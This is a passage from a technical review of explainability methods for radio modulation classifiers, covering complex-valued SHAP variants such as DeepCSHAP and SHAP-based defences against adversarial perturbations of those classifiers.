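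Joint training produced the best accuracy at trained SNRs but the worst explanations. With independent training, the estimates of the fifth property form separate peaks for the different values of $M$. With joint training, the peaks for 16 and 64 merge. The encoding probably contributes to this, since the values for 16QAM (0.25) and 64QAM (0.167) are only 0.083 apart, while those for BPSK and QPSK are 0.5 apart. The two QAM types have the same values for the other four properties, so once the fifth no longer separates them, the named properties can't explain a choice between them. The jointly trained network may no longer distinguish the two types, or it may do so through small deviations in the five values that are unrelated to the properties they are named after, in which case the explanation would look clear but be wrong.

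Wong and McPherson also tested six modulations that were absent from training. The estimates for analog or digital, amplitude and phase stayed accurate, but those for frequency and number of symbols got worse, especially for wideband FM and two forms of frequency-shift modulation that differ most from the training signals.

Independent training largely settles whether explanations of the final step are faithful, because that step predicts the modulation from the five estimates alone. The first step is as opaque as before. A network with almost ten million weights classifies a signal as phase-modulated, and only a heat map or a similar method could indicate which samples led to that result.

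### Explanations in words

Vision-language models, which accept images and text and answer in text, offer explanations that need no interpretation. In *Seeing Radio* (January 2026), Zou, Wang and colleagues converted simulated signals from 57 modulations into pictures. Each picture showed a spectrogram (a plot of signal strength over time and frequency), short traces of $I$ and $Q$, or both side by side. The model had to pick the right modulation from ten options.

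Without special training, two open models scored 10% to 15%, barely above chance, and the small commercial model GPT-5 nano reached 18% at best. Zou and colleagues then fine-tuned the open models on 40,000 examples, which raised accuracy on the combined pictures to 89–91%. *When Does Multimodal AI Help?* (2026) cites this as over 90% across 57 modulation classes, but the models were choosing among ten. When one of them chose among all 57, it reached 56%, slightly better than conventional image networks after much longer training.

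Zou and colleagues asked the model to give a reason along with its answer. In the one example they print, the model correctly identifies an FM signal from its I/Q traces, explaining that the waveform contains harmonics at regular intervals and has complex temporal patterns. Most of the nine other options also have complex temporal patterns, and nothing in the explanation rules out a close relative such as 4FSK, which also varies the frequency.

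Zou and colleagues did not test whether such reasons reflect how the model decides. The fine-tuning included no explanations, and the benchmark's standard prompts allowed only the name of the modulation as an answer, so the high accuracies are for answers given without reasons. Zou and colleagues suggest highlighting the visual evidence and trying counterfactual examples as future work. A counterfactual test would be easy to set up with simulated signals, because one could remove only the harmonics that the model cites and see whether the answer changes.

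Their accuracy figures are more informative about what the model uses. They trained it on all three kinds of picture, so withholding the spectrogram or the traces doesn't give it an unfamiliar input. One model recognised 33% of the phase-shift signals from the spectrogram alone and 95% from the I/Q traces alone. For OFDM signals, it recognised 89% from the spectrogram and 43% from the traces. This makes sense, because the spectrogram discards phase, and a short trace of OFDM looks much like noise. For QAM, the model did better with the traces alone (81%) than with both pictures together (71%), so it evidently doesn't always rely on the more useful picture.

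*RF-GPT* (2026), a follow-up from the same research group, does train a model to describe signals. The model learns from synthetic spectrograms with detailed captions, which software derives from the known settings of each simulated signal. This training can make the descriptions more accurate, and anyone can check them against the settings. But the captions contain no information about how the model classifies signals, so a model could learn to describe a signal perfectly and still classify it by a shortcut missing from its description.

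## SHAP for complex-valued networks

A model that measures the power of one I/Q sample computes

$$f(I,Q) = I^2 + Q^2.$$

Suppose the sample has amplitude 1 and the baseline is zero. The output is then 1 at every phase. Because the formula adds a term for $I$ to a term for $Q$, the Shapley values (average marginal contributions) are $I^2$ and $Q^2$. At a phase of 0°, the sample is $1 + 0j$ and $I$ receives all the credit. At 45°, $I$ and $Q$ receive half each, and at 90°, $Q$ receives all of it. Integrated gradients give the same values. The attributions therefore change with the receiver's phase reference, even though the transmitted symbol and the model's output stay the same.

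This makes separate scores for $I$ and $Q$ hard to interpret. The model in *Generalizable and Interpretable RF Fingerprinting with Shapelet-Enhanced Large Language Models* (2026) identifies devices by matching their signals to short learned waveforms. On one dataset, most of these waveforms match the $I$ component and few match $Q$, possibly because the devices are easy enough to tell apart from $I$ alone. This imbalance may describe the model correctly, but it doesn't identify a property of the transmitters, because rotating the signal by 90° would move the same waveform from $I$ to $Q$.

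### One feature per complex sample

Treating the complex sample $z = I + jQ$ as a single feature, so that $I$ and $Q$ are always present or missing together, fixes the problem for the power model. The sample's credit is then $f(z) - f(0) = 1$ at every phase.

This also works for longer recordings, under two conditions. The first is that the model's output stays the same when the whole recording rotates:

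$$f(e^{j\theta}z) = f(z).$$

The second is a baseline of zero. To compute a Shapley value, the analyst keeps some samples and sets the others to zero. Applying the rotation before or after this step gives the same result, so the model's output for every subset of samples, and therefore every Shapley value, is the same as without the rotation. Grouping also halves the number of features, from 256 to 128 for a recording of 128 samples.

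Adding separate scores for $I$ and $Q$ does not always give the same result as treating each complex sample as one feature. For example, let $f = |z_1|^4 |z_2|^2$, with both samples at amplitude 1. If whole samples are the features, each receives one half at every phase, because the output is zero unless both are present. If the analyst scores the four $I$ and $Q$ components separately and adds the scores for each sample, each sample still receives one half when both phases are 0°. When both phases are 45°, $z_1$ receives 0.583 and $z_2$ receives 0.417, although the output is still 1.

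A baseline taken from another recording can make the Shapley values depend on the recording's overall phase. For example, with $f = |z_1 + z_2|^2$ and a baseline of 1 for both samples, the recording $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = 0$ gives Shapley values of 0 and −3 for the whole samples. Rotating the recording by 180° to $z_1 = -1$, $z_2 = 0$ changes them to −2 and −1, although the output is still 1. This happens because the subsets mix rotated samples with unrotated baseline samples, which changes the phase between them. Averaging over many baseline recordings with evenly spread phases would avoid this.

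Many trained networks fail the first condition. In *When do complex-valued neural networks help?*, Kumar (2026) trained several networks to classify simulated phase-shift signals and then rotated the test signals by a fixed angle. Accuracy fell from 82.1% to 25.2% for a complex-valued network and from 72.8% to 24.6% for a real-valued network on $I$ and $Q$, both below the 33% or so expected from guessing. Random rotations during training raised the accuracies on rotated signals only to 65.4% and 58.0%.

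If a network's output changes with phase, its attributions should too. To tell whether a change in attributions comes from the network or the explanation method, an analyst can rotate the phase of a recording in small steps and log both the output and the attributions. If the attributions change while the output stays constant, the explanation method is the likely cause.

### Networks that compute with complex numbers

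A complex-valued network takes $z$ as one number and has complex weights. Multiplying a sample by the weight $a + jb$ gives

$$(a+jb)(I+jQ) = (aI - bQ) + j(bI + aQ).$$

A real-valued layer that maps $I$ and $Q$ to two new values can use any four weights. A complex weight has only two free numbers, which determine all four. Kumar proves that a linear layer commutes with phase rotation if and only if its weights satisfy this restriction. Turning the input by 30° then turns the layer's output by 30°. The whole network may not behave this way, because biases and nonlinear steps can break the symmetry, as the rotation test showed.

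In *On the Parameter Selection of Phase-transmittance Radial Basis Function Neural Networks*, Soares, Mayer and Arantes (2024) list equalisation, channel estimation, beamforming and decoding as tasks in which complex-valued networks do well. In *Deep Complex Networks for Protocol-Agnostic Radio Frequency Device Fingerprinting in the Wild*, Agadakos, Agadakos and colleagues (2019) used such networks on raw recordings of Wi-Fi and of the position messages that aircraft broadcast. They warn against normalising the real part $I$ and the imaginary part $Q$ independently, because the relation between the two also contains information. For example, doubling $I$ and leaving $Q$ unchanged moves a sample at 45° to about 27°. Their network therefore normalises each pair as a two-dimensional vector, using the covariance between its parts. The same reasoning counts against explaining the two parts independently.

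The accuracy advantage of complex-valued networks can be small. Kumar compared complex-valued and real-valued networks on BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK signals from RadioML 2018.01A. When all networks used the training settings that were best for the complex-valued one, it was 22.94 percentage points more accurate than the best real-valued network. When each type of network used its own best settings from the same search, the lead shrank to 2.46 points. The larger gap arose mainly because a high learning rate stopped some of the real-valued networks from learning at all.

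An engineer who needs explanations could therefore often replace the complex network with little loss and use ordinary SHAP software, though $I$ and $Q$ would still need to be grouped. But some systems already have complex-valued networks, and their designers have wanted to explain them. According to *DeepCSHAP* (Eilers and Jiang, 2024), Mayer and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could not explain their beamforming network because SHAP did not support complex values.

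### Why Deep SHAP's multipliers fail

Deep SHAP, the version of SHAP that passes contributions backwards through a network, expresses each contribution as a slope. If input $x_i$ has the contribution $\phi_i$ and the baseline value $x'_i$, its multiplier is

$$m_i = \frac{\phi_i}{x_i - x'_i}.$$

For $f = x^2$, input 3 and baseline 0, the contribution is 9 and the multiplier is 3. Deep SHAP finds such multipliers for each layer, which is easy because single layers are simple functions. It then combines them with a chain rule, much as backpropagation combines derivatives. Finally, it multiplies the result by $x_i - x'_i$ to get each input's contribution.

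For real numbers, the multiplier of a smooth function approaches the ordinary derivative as the baseline approaches the input. Eilers and Jiang point out that this fails for most complex-valued networks. The power model $f = |z|^2$ shows why. Let the input be 1, and place the baseline at a distance of 0.01 in different directions:

| Input minus baseline | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| $0.01$ (real direction) | about $2$ |
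| $0.01\,e^{j45°}$ | about $1 - j$ |
| $0.01j$ (imaginary direction) | about $0$ |

These values remain different as the distance shrinks toward zero. The function has a single slope only if the quotient approaches the same value from every direction, in which case the function is called complex-differentiable, or holomorphic.

Useful networks are rarely holomorphic. A classifier must output real scores, and a holomorphic function that takes only real values is constant. For activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers, Kumar cites Liouville's theorem, under which any function that is bounded and holomorphic on the whole complex plane is constant. Designers usually give up holomorphy, often by using CReLU, which sets negative real parts and negative imaginary parts to zero separately.

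Training has the same problem, and its solution is Wirtinger calculus, which treats a complex function as a function of two real variables. It uses two derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z} = \frac12\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial I} - j\frac{\partial f}{\partial Q}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial \bar z} = \frac12\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial I} + j\frac{\partial f}{\partial Q}\right),$$

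where $\bar z = I - jQ$ is the complex conjugate. For a holomorphic function, the second derivative is zero. For a real-valued function, the second derivative points in the direction in which the function rises fastest. In the power model it equals $z$, so it points straight away from the origin, as it should for a function that grows with amplitude.

### How DeepCSHAP assigns credit

Eilers and Jiang built DeepCSHAP on the same idea of using two slopes instead of one. They leave the Shapley formula unchanged and add or remove each complex number as a whole, so the definition already keeps the real and imaginary parts together, as the power model requires. The rest of the method computes the values quickly in a deep network.

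For each layer, DeepCSHAP first splits the contribution of a complex input in two. The partial contribution $\phi_R$ is the change from adding the real part while the imaginary part is still missing, averaged over subsets of the other inputs with the Shapley weights. $\phi_I$ is the change from then adding the imaginary part, averaged in the same way. The two add up to the full contribution. In the power model they are $I^2$ and $Q^2$, so they change with phase, as in the opening example. Eilers and Jiang state that the partial contributions have no meaning of their own and are used only in the calculation.

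Next, DeepCSHAP divides each partial contribution by the matching part of the difference $\Delta z$ between input and baseline:

$$m_R = \frac{\phi_R}{\mathrm{Re}(\Delta z)}, \qquad m_I = \frac{\phi_I}{\mathrm{Im}(\Delta z)}.$$

Both denominators are real, which avoids the complex quotient that had no limit. If a denominator is smaller than $10^{-6}$, the software uses the corresponding derivative instead. The partial multipliers then form a pair that mirrors the two Wirtinger derivatives:

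$$m_z = \tfrac12(m_R - j m_I), \qquad m_{\bar z} = \tfrac12(m_R + j m_I).$$

A chain rule connects the layers. Suppose a layer $g$ turns inputs $y_k$ into values $x_i = g_i(y)$, and the rest of the network, $f$, turns these into a class score. In the form that agrees with Wirtinger calculus, the rule is

$$m_{y_k}(h) = \sum_i \Big[ m_{y_k}(g_i)\, m_{x_i}(f) + m_{y_k}(\bar g_i)\, m_{\bar x_i}(f) \Big],$$

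where $h$ is the combination of $g$ and $f$, and $\bar g_i$ is the conjugate of $g_i$. The rule for $m_{\bar y_k}(h)$ is the same with $\bar y_k$ in place of $y_k$. The second term is the difference from ordinary Deep SHAP. It uses the second multiplier of $f$, which is zero if $f$ is linear, so the term then disappears.

After the last step backwards, DeepCSHAP recovers the contribution of each input:

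$$\phi_k = (m_{y_k} + m_{\bar y_k})\,\mathrm{Re}(\Delta y_k) + (m_{y_k} - m_{\bar y_k})\,j\,\mathrm{Im}(\Delta y_k).$$

For a real class score, $m_{\bar y}$ is the conjugate of $m_y$, so only one of them has to be computed. Linear layers also take less work because their multipliers equal the Wirtinger derivatives, which don't depend on the input. Max pooling keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, but complex numbers have no natural order, so complex-valued networks usually keep the value with the largest magnitude. Eilers and Jiang derived a separate algorithm for the contributions in that case.

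A small network with two inputs illustrates the calculation and a weakness. The first layer adds the inputs, and the second outputs the magnitude of the sum:

$$h = |y_1 + y_2|, \qquad y_1 = 1, \qquad y_2 = j.$$

The inputs are $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = j$, and the baseline is zero. Their sum is $1 + j$, which has magnitude 1.414. When the real part of the sum enters first, the magnitude rises from 0 to 1, so $\phi_R = 1$. Adding the imaginary part then raises the magnitude from 1 to 1.414, so $\phi_I = 0.414$. Both parts of $\Delta z$ equal 1, so the partial multipliers are also 1 and 0.414. The addition layer passes them on unchanged. Because $y_1$ is purely real and $y_2$ is purely imaginary, $y_1$ receives an attribution of 1 and $y_2$ receives 0.414.

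The exact Shapley values are 0.707 for each input, since the two have the same amplitude and play the same role. Rotating both inputs by 90°, so that $y_1 = j$ and $y_2 = -1$, leaves the output at 1.414 but swaps the layer-by-layer scores, which become 0.414 for $y_1$ and 1 for $y_2$.

The cause is that the real part always comes first. Averaging over both orders would give 0.707 each in this example. Splitting the second layer into two steps, one that computes $|x|^2$ and one that takes the square root, would give the same result. DeepCSHAP is thus an approximation whose result can depend on how a programmer divides the network into layers. Its definition treats a complex number as one feature, but phase rotation can still change the calculated scores.

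### From a complex gradient to one score

Gradient methods are simpler to adapt, and Eilers and Jiang did this as well. They replaced the ordinary derivative with $\partial f/\partial \bar z$. The result is a complex number for each input, which a saliency map cannot show as a single colour. They tried two ways to reduce it to one real number, its magnitude and the sum of its real and imaginary parts. For the power model with amplitude 1, the derivative is $z$ itself, and the scores are:

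| Phase | Magnitude | Real part plus imaginary part |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 1 | 1.41 |
| 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 135° | 1 | 0 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 |
| 225° | 1 | −1.41 |

The magnitude is constant, but it discards the sign. If a model computes $|z_1|^2 - |z_2|^2$ and both samples have amplitude 1, both receive a score of 1, even though the first raises the output and the second lowers it. The sum has a sign, but here the sign depends on an arbitrary phase reference. At 135° the two parts cancel, so a map would show the only input as irrelevant.

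Multiplying by the input offers a way out if the multiplication pairs the right quantities. The score

$$I\frac{\partial f}{\partial I} + Q\frac{\partial f}{\partial Q} = 2\,\mathrm{Re}\left(z\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)$$

is the rate at which the output changes as the sample's amplitude grows in proportion. In the example with two samples, it equals 2 for $z_1$ and −2 for $z_2$ at every phase. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline, added up over $I$ and $Q$, give 1 and −1 and are equally stable. Plain complex multiplication of $z$ by $\partial f/\partial \bar z$ would give $z^2$ in the power model, and the sum of its parts changes from 1 at 0° to −1 at 90°. A programmer who forgets one conjugate could therefore produce a map that depends strongly on phase and looks perfectly normal.

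Eilers and Jiang also adapted guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients during the backward pass. "Negative" has no obvious meaning for a complex number, so they defined two versions. One keeps a gradient only if both its real and imaginary parts are positive. The other treats the two parts separately and sets any negative part to zero.

### Tests on digits and radar patches

The first experiment used MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, and a complex-valued convolutional network that classified them with 88% accuracy, which is modest for this dataset. Eilers and Jiang followed a test from earlier work on real-valued networks. They took an image of one digit, such as an 8, and chose another digit as the target, such as a 3. Each method scored every pixel for both digits. They then removed up to 20% of the pixels, choosing those with the highest scores for the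 8 relative to the 3, and measured how far the network's output shifted towards the 3.

DeepCSHAP produced the largest change. Gradient times input and integrated gradients came fairly close when they used the sum of the real and imaginary parts. The versions that used magnitude did poorly, except for guided backpropagation.

The test favours signed scores because it is meant to find pixels that support one digit against another. A magnitude cannot distinguish support from opposition, so its poor result is expected. The images are also real-valued, so the experiment cannot show what happens when the phase reference changes. Deletion is unusually easy to interpret here too, because zero is the black background of an MNIST image.

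The second experiment used 276,571 patches of radar images from three North American city areas. Each patch has 100 by 100 complex pixels in two channels for different polarisations of the radar wave. It belongs to one of seven classes, such as forest, water or industrial land. The patches are too noisy for a person to judge an explanation by eye, so Eilers and Jiang gave the network two patches of different classes at once and trained it to classify both. It reached 93% accuracy.

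This design provides something close to a known correct answer. If the network names "forest" and "water", the explanation for "forest" should rest on the forest patch. The score is the share of all contributions that falls on the correct patch:

$$\frac{C_{\text{correct}}}{C_{\text{correct}} + C_{\text{other}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the other patch's contributions add up to zero. With signed contributions, the score exceeds 1 if the other patch counts against the class. Eilers and Jiang regard any score of at least 1 as good.

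The magnitude scores had medians around 0.5, meaning the wrong patch received about as much importance as the right one. The summed versions of the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients had medians around 1. DeepCSHAP again did best, and all versions of guided backpropagation did poorly.

The formula explains part of this gap. Suppose the pixels of the correct patch contribute +5 and −2, and those of the other patch contribute +2 and −2. The score is $3/(3+0) = 1$ with signs and $7/(7+4) = 0.64$ without them. Noise that cancels in a signed sum therefore still lowers a magnitude score. The signed score can also be misleading. If the correct patch contributes −2 and the other patch +1, the score is $-2/-1 = 2$, which looks excellent although both patches have the wrong sign. DeepCSHAP is partly protected against this because its contributions must add up to the change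 in output, a constraint that summed gradients lack.

The test is also coarse, because a method that spread its credit evenly over the whole correct patch would score 1 without singling out any useful pixels. An explanation of a radio signal usually needs to identify the few samples or subcarriers that matter within one recording.

Eilers and Jiang confirmed that their software matches the theory. Missing inputs always received a contribution of zero, and the contributions added up to the output with an average error of 0.0035 on the radar network, whose output averaged 129. But neither experiment rotated the inputs, so they give no evidence about the swap in the two-input example. Eilers and Jiang could easily have multiplied all the radar pixels by the same $e^{j\theta}$ and repeated the explanation.

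DeepCSHAP took 132 milliseconds per digit and 380 per radar example, while a plain gradient took about 5 and 57. Integrated gradients took about 23 and 302 milliseconds, but with only five steps along the path, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300. With 20 steps, it would have taken about 1.2 seconds per radar example, about three times as long as DeepCSHAP, but it might also have scored better on quality.

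No published work seems to have applied DeepCSHAP to a communications signal yet. A modulation classifier would be a natural first case, because an analyst can rotate the phase of simulated recordings and check both the output and the scores. *CVKAN* (Wolff, Eilers and Jiang, 2025), a later paper from the DeepCSHAP researchers, instead develops a complex-valued form of the Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns simple functions that a person can plot and inspect. The paper tests this network on mathematical functions, physical formulae and a dataset from knot theory.

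Migus (2025), in *Newton-Puiseux Analysis for Interpretability and Calibration of Complex-Valued Neural Networks*, criticises existing complex versions of SHAP and similar tools for splitting numbers into real and imaginary parts or reducing them to magnitudes. His alternative takes an input the network is unsure about, samples the difference between two class scores around it, fits a degree-four polynomial, and breaks that polynomial into simpler branches that describe how the decision can flip. He applied it to a synthetic problem and to heartbeat recordings, each compressed to two complex numbers. A degree-four polynomial in two variables has 15 coefficients, but one for a recording of 128 I/Q samples would have about 12 million, so the signal would first have to be drastically reduced.

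### Magnitude and phase as separate inputs

Another option is to describe each sample by its magnitude $r$ and phase $\theta$ instead of using complex arithmetic. The power model becomes $f = r^2$, so the magnitude receives all the credit at every phase, as an engineer would expect. Polar MKAN, a network from August 2026, takes magnitude and phase separately and has a reported disentanglement score of 57.2%. Disentanglement is how well a model keeps different factors apart, so even a high score would not show that an explanation of either factor is faithful.

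Kumar's experiments tested magnitude and phase separately. On phase-shift signals, a network given only the magnitude performed at chance, while one given only the phase reached 73.5%. On QAM signals, the magnitude-only network did best at 52.4%, compared with 50.9% for the complex-valued network and 48.7% for the phase-only network. These comparisons measure which coordinate contains enough information for the task without using an attribution method, but a network that receives both may combine them in its own way.

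Shapley values still depend on the receiver's phase reference when phase is a separate input. Suppose a detector compares the phases of two samples, $f = \cos(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$, with a baseline of 0° for both. If the phases are 0° and 90°, the Shapley values are 0 and −1. If the receiver's reference shifts so that the phases are −90° and 0°, the values become −1 and 0. All the credit moves from the second sample to the first, although the phase difference and the output are unchanged. Using the phase difference as the input would solve this, because a constant rotation cancels out. A constant frequency offset adds the same amount to every difference between neighbouring samples.

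Phase also wraps around. Angles of 179° and −179° are only 2° apart, but as plain numbers they differ by 358. Kumar avoids this jump by using $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ as inputs. This helps the network, but the shares of these two features change with rotation exactly as those of $I$ and $Q$ do, so they should be added and removed together in the Shapley calculation. Setting both to zero is a poor baseline, because no angle has both a cosine and a sine of zero.

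The most serious limitation is at low amplitude, because the phase is undefined at $r = 0$ and a little noise can turn it in any direction near zero. *PolarBM* (2026) explicitly models this dependence in audio signals, with a phase that is nearly certain when the magnitude is large and spreads evenly around the circle as the magnitude approaches zero. SHAP software that fills in magnitude and phase independently may pair the random phase of a silent moment with the magnitude of a strong symbol, creating a sample with a clear but meaningless phase.

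In a radio recording, low-magnitude samples occur during fades and pauses, and on transitions that pass near the centre of the constellation. The transition between opposite BPSK symbols passes straight through the centre. Phase attributions for these samples may reflect mostly noise, even if the calculation is exact. An analyst could exclude the phases of samples whose magnitude is below the noise level, or weight phases by magnitude, but a network trained on the raw phases may still have learned to use the noisy ones.

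## SHAP as a defence for modulation classifiers under attack

An attacker can change a modulation classifier's answer by transmitting a weak disturbance that adds to the signal on its way to the receiver, even if the disturbance is almost invisible in a plot. A group at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics has tried to counter this by using SHAP to score the I/Q samples of attacked recordings. They delete the samples that push the classifier away from the right answer and retrain it on the rest. Accuracy under attack rises considerably, but the experiments don't establish that the SHAP scores are the reason.

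### The cost of Shapley values on I/Q samples

With $I$ and $Q$ as separate features, an exact Shapley calculation for 128 I/Q samples needs the model's output for

$$2^{256} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{77}$$

subsets. Treating each complex sample as one feature leaves $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. A computer that evaluated a billion subsets per second would need some $10^{22}$ years for a single recording.

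The defence uses expected gradients instead, a method that Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, developed from integrated gradients. Where integrated gradients use one baseline, expected gradients average over many, drawn from a background set $D$ of real recordings:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

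Each draw picks a random background recording and a random point on the line between it and the input, and computes one gradient there. With 5,000 background recordings and 20 steps each, ordinary integrated gradients would need 100,000 gradients per input. The SHAP software makes 200 draws by default. Each gradient covers all 256 features but only one output, so scoring 330 recordings for eleven modulations takes 726,000 gradients at that setting, which is feasible for a small network.

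This saving reduces accuracy. Expected gradients can differ from Shapley values for the same reason that integrated gradients did in the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Random sampling adds further error, which can flip the sign of scores near zero, and the defence relies on those signs. The software can report the variance of its estimates, which would help identify uncertain signs.

### Deleting the negative samples

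In *Information Importance-Aware Defense against Adversarial Attack for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a convolutional layer and an LSTM on RadioML2016.10a. They used 5,000 recordings as the background set and attacked another 330 whose modulation they knew. For every misclassified recording, they computed how much each sample contributed to the probability of the correct modulation. They then summed these contributions over $I$, $Q$ and all the misclassified recordings to get one total for each of the 128 positions.

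Wang and colleagues state the strength of an attack as the largest change to any input value. At strengths of 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1, the totals were negative at 73, 78, 64 and 60 positions. At the two higher strengths, they deleted all the negative positions, about half of each recording. At the two lower strengths, the network still classified a larger share of the recordings correctly, and a position that hurt the misclassified ones might help the others. They therefore chose the positions from the scores of all 330 recordings instead.

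Shortened recordings no longer fit the network, so the researchers halved the size of one later layer and fine-tuned the network by briefly continuing its training on shortened recordings. On 6,600 attacked test recordings, this improved classification by 15% to 20%, depending on the strength of the attack. It did better at every strength than adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked signals. Fine-tuning without shortening the recordings did about as well at low strengths but clearly worse at high ones.

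### "Cognitive difficulty" and what a negative score means

The successor, SHAP-AFT, adds a theoretical argument. Dong, Wang and colleagues present it in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, from September 2025. They take the "cognitive difficulty" $D(X)$ of a classification task $X$ to rise with the network's loss,

$$D(X) \propto -\sum_n \log p_n,$$

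where $p_n$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct modulation of recording $n$. The "cognitive information" from an attack $Y$ is then

$$C(X;Y) = D(X) - D(X|Y).$$

If an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.2, the loss on that recording rises from 0.11 to 1.61 and $C$ is −1.50. Dong and colleagues call this negative information and contrast it with mutual information, the usual measure in information theory, which is never negative. The contrast is unsurprising, because mutual information describes what an ideal predictor could gain from additional data, whereas the cognitive difficulty $D$ is the loss of one particular network.

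The connection with SHAP comes from writing the correct probability as a baseline value plus the scores of the 128 samples:

$$p \approx \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{128} \phi_i.$$

Dong and colleagues argue that without an attack the scores are generally all positive, because every received sample supports the correct answer. The attack makes some scores negative, so deleting the samples with negative scores should raise $p$ and lower the loss.

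The first part of this argument doesn't follow from the equation, which constrains only the sum of the scores. If $p$ is 0.9 and the baseline value is 0.1, the scores must add up to 0.8. They could be 128 equal positive scores, or 100 scores of 0.01 and 28 of about −0.007. Ordinary noise can shift a BPSK sample towards a QPSK point, and such a sample should count against BPSK even without an attacker. The supporting plot aggregates scores over 330 recordings, which can hide negative scores in individual recordings.

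Nor does a negative score guarantee that deletion will help. Suppose a model has two inputs and gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 with neither, 0.1 with only the first, 0.6 with only the second, and 0.8 with both. The exact Shapley value of the first input is

$$\tfrac12(0.1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(0.8 - 0.6) = -0.1.$$

Yet deleting that input lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) describe this as part of a general problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They prove that for reasonably flexible models, SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds to a change in a feature. They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Here, one could delete each of the 128 positions in turn and measure the accuracy on the 330 recordings, which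 takes 42,240 ordinary evaluations instead of the 726,000 gradients.

### SHAP-AFT in practice

SHAP-AFT first uses a second network to decide whether a recording is under attack. This network recognises about 97% of unattacked recordings, which go to the original classifier. The defence deletes a list of positions from the others. To choose these positions, Dong and colleagues again score 330 attacked recordings of known modulation, now against a background of 330 attacked recordings. They add the scores for $I$ and $Q$ because the two are too closely related to consider separately. Then they average over the recordings and delete only the $m$ most negative positions, since a position that harms the classification of one modulation may help that of another. They don't state the value of $m$. Finally, they adapt the classifier with 2,000 attacked and shortened recordings, plus 400 for validation.

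SHAP-AFT was tested against four standard attacks, FGSM, BIM, PGD and C&W, on recordings with an SNR above 7 dB. Under BIM, it improved accuracy over the undefended classifier by about 15%, 38%, 49% and 51% at strengths of 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. At the highest strength, the gains were about 25% under FGSM and 34% under PGD. Under C&W, where the number of optimisation steps set the attack strength, SHAP-AFT beat adversarial training and random smoothing by more than 20%. Random smoothing adds random noise to the input several times and combines the classifier's answers. Adversarial training was competitive mainly when the attack resembled the one used in training, as with PGD at strengths of 0.025 and below.

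An attack strength of 0.1 is hard to interpret without the scale of the signals. If each recording has unit energy, as O'Shea and West describe, a typical $I$ or $Q$ value is about 0.06. Changing every value by 0.1 would then add a disturbance with more than twice the signal's energy. Dong and colleagues describe most of their disturbances as imperceptible, so they may have rescaled the recordings, but they don't give a scale. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026), which tests a newer defence on recordings of 1,024 samples, describes even a strength of 0.2 as barely perceptible.

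### Two checks that any additive method would pass

Dong and colleagues check the scores in two main ways. First, they find that the scores fall as the attack gets stronger. Second, they add up the scores for each pair of true and predicted modulation, and the resulting heat map resembles the confusion matrix, the table of how often the classifier mistakes one modulation for another. Wang and colleagues had already used the second check and concluded that it showed SHAP was reliable.

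Both results follow almost entirely from arithmetic. Apart from sampling error, the scores of a recording add up to the network's output minus its average output on the background set. The eleven probabilities for each background recording add up to 1. If all modulations are equally common among the scored recordings, the average total score for the correct modulation is therefore

$$\bar p_{\text{correct}} - \tfrac{1}{11}.$$

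An attack that lowers the network's confidence in the correct answer has to lower this total, regardless of which samples the method attributes the drop to. The heat map contains the network's average probabilities minus a constant for each predicted modulation, so it has to look like the confusion matrix. A method that distributed the same totals at random over the 128 positions would pass both checks.

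The comparison with plain fine-tuning is better evidence. When Dong and colleagues repeated SHAP-AFT without the deletion step, accuracy was significantly lower, especially under strong attacks, so deletion contributes something beyond the additional training. The choice of positions may not matter in this dataset, however. O'Shea and colleagues say the recordings have random time offsets, so position 57 may be the centre of a symbol in one recording and a transition in the next, yet the defence deletes the same positions from every recording. Any consistent difference between positions must come mainly from how the network processes its input, from the attack, or from chance.

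### What simpler deletion achieves

Neither paper compares SHAP with deleting the same number of positions at random, at regular intervals or by signal power. *Fast Deep Learning for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2019) gives some idea of what to expect. It reports that signals in an early RadioML dataset are sampled about six times as fast as necessary. Without any attack, a ResNet given every second sample was more accurate than one given all of them at SNRs from 2 to 10 dB. Keeping the samples with the largest magnitude worked less well than regular spacing but better than random selection, as long as at least one sample in eight remained. Selecting by magnitude chooses different positions in each recording. A fixed list based on average power would be close to a random one here, because recordings cut at random times should have about the same average power at every position.

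Yi and El Gamal (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Deep Modulation Classification with Data-driven Subsampling*, tested such rules under attack, on a related dataset with ten modulations. Their learned rules rank positions by how much each contributes to the accuracy of a trained network, so they resemble a defence based on attributions. All the classifiers were ResNets that received 64 of the 128 samples, and the accuracies are averages over SNRs from −20 to 18 dB:

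| How the 64 samples were chosen | No attack | Attacker doesn't know the choice | Attacker knows the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every second sample | 59.3% | 52.1% | 34.9% |
| Ranking by a ResNet | 56.4% | 46.6% | 33.0% |
| Ranking by a convolutional network | 56.3% | 45.7% | 29.9% |
| Ranking by a convolutional network with LSTM layers | 56.2% | 45.4% | 32.8% |
| The three rankings combined | 56.9% | 44.4% | 33.6% |

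Taking every second sample, which requires no explanation of the model, was best in every column. It was also best with 32 and 16 samples.

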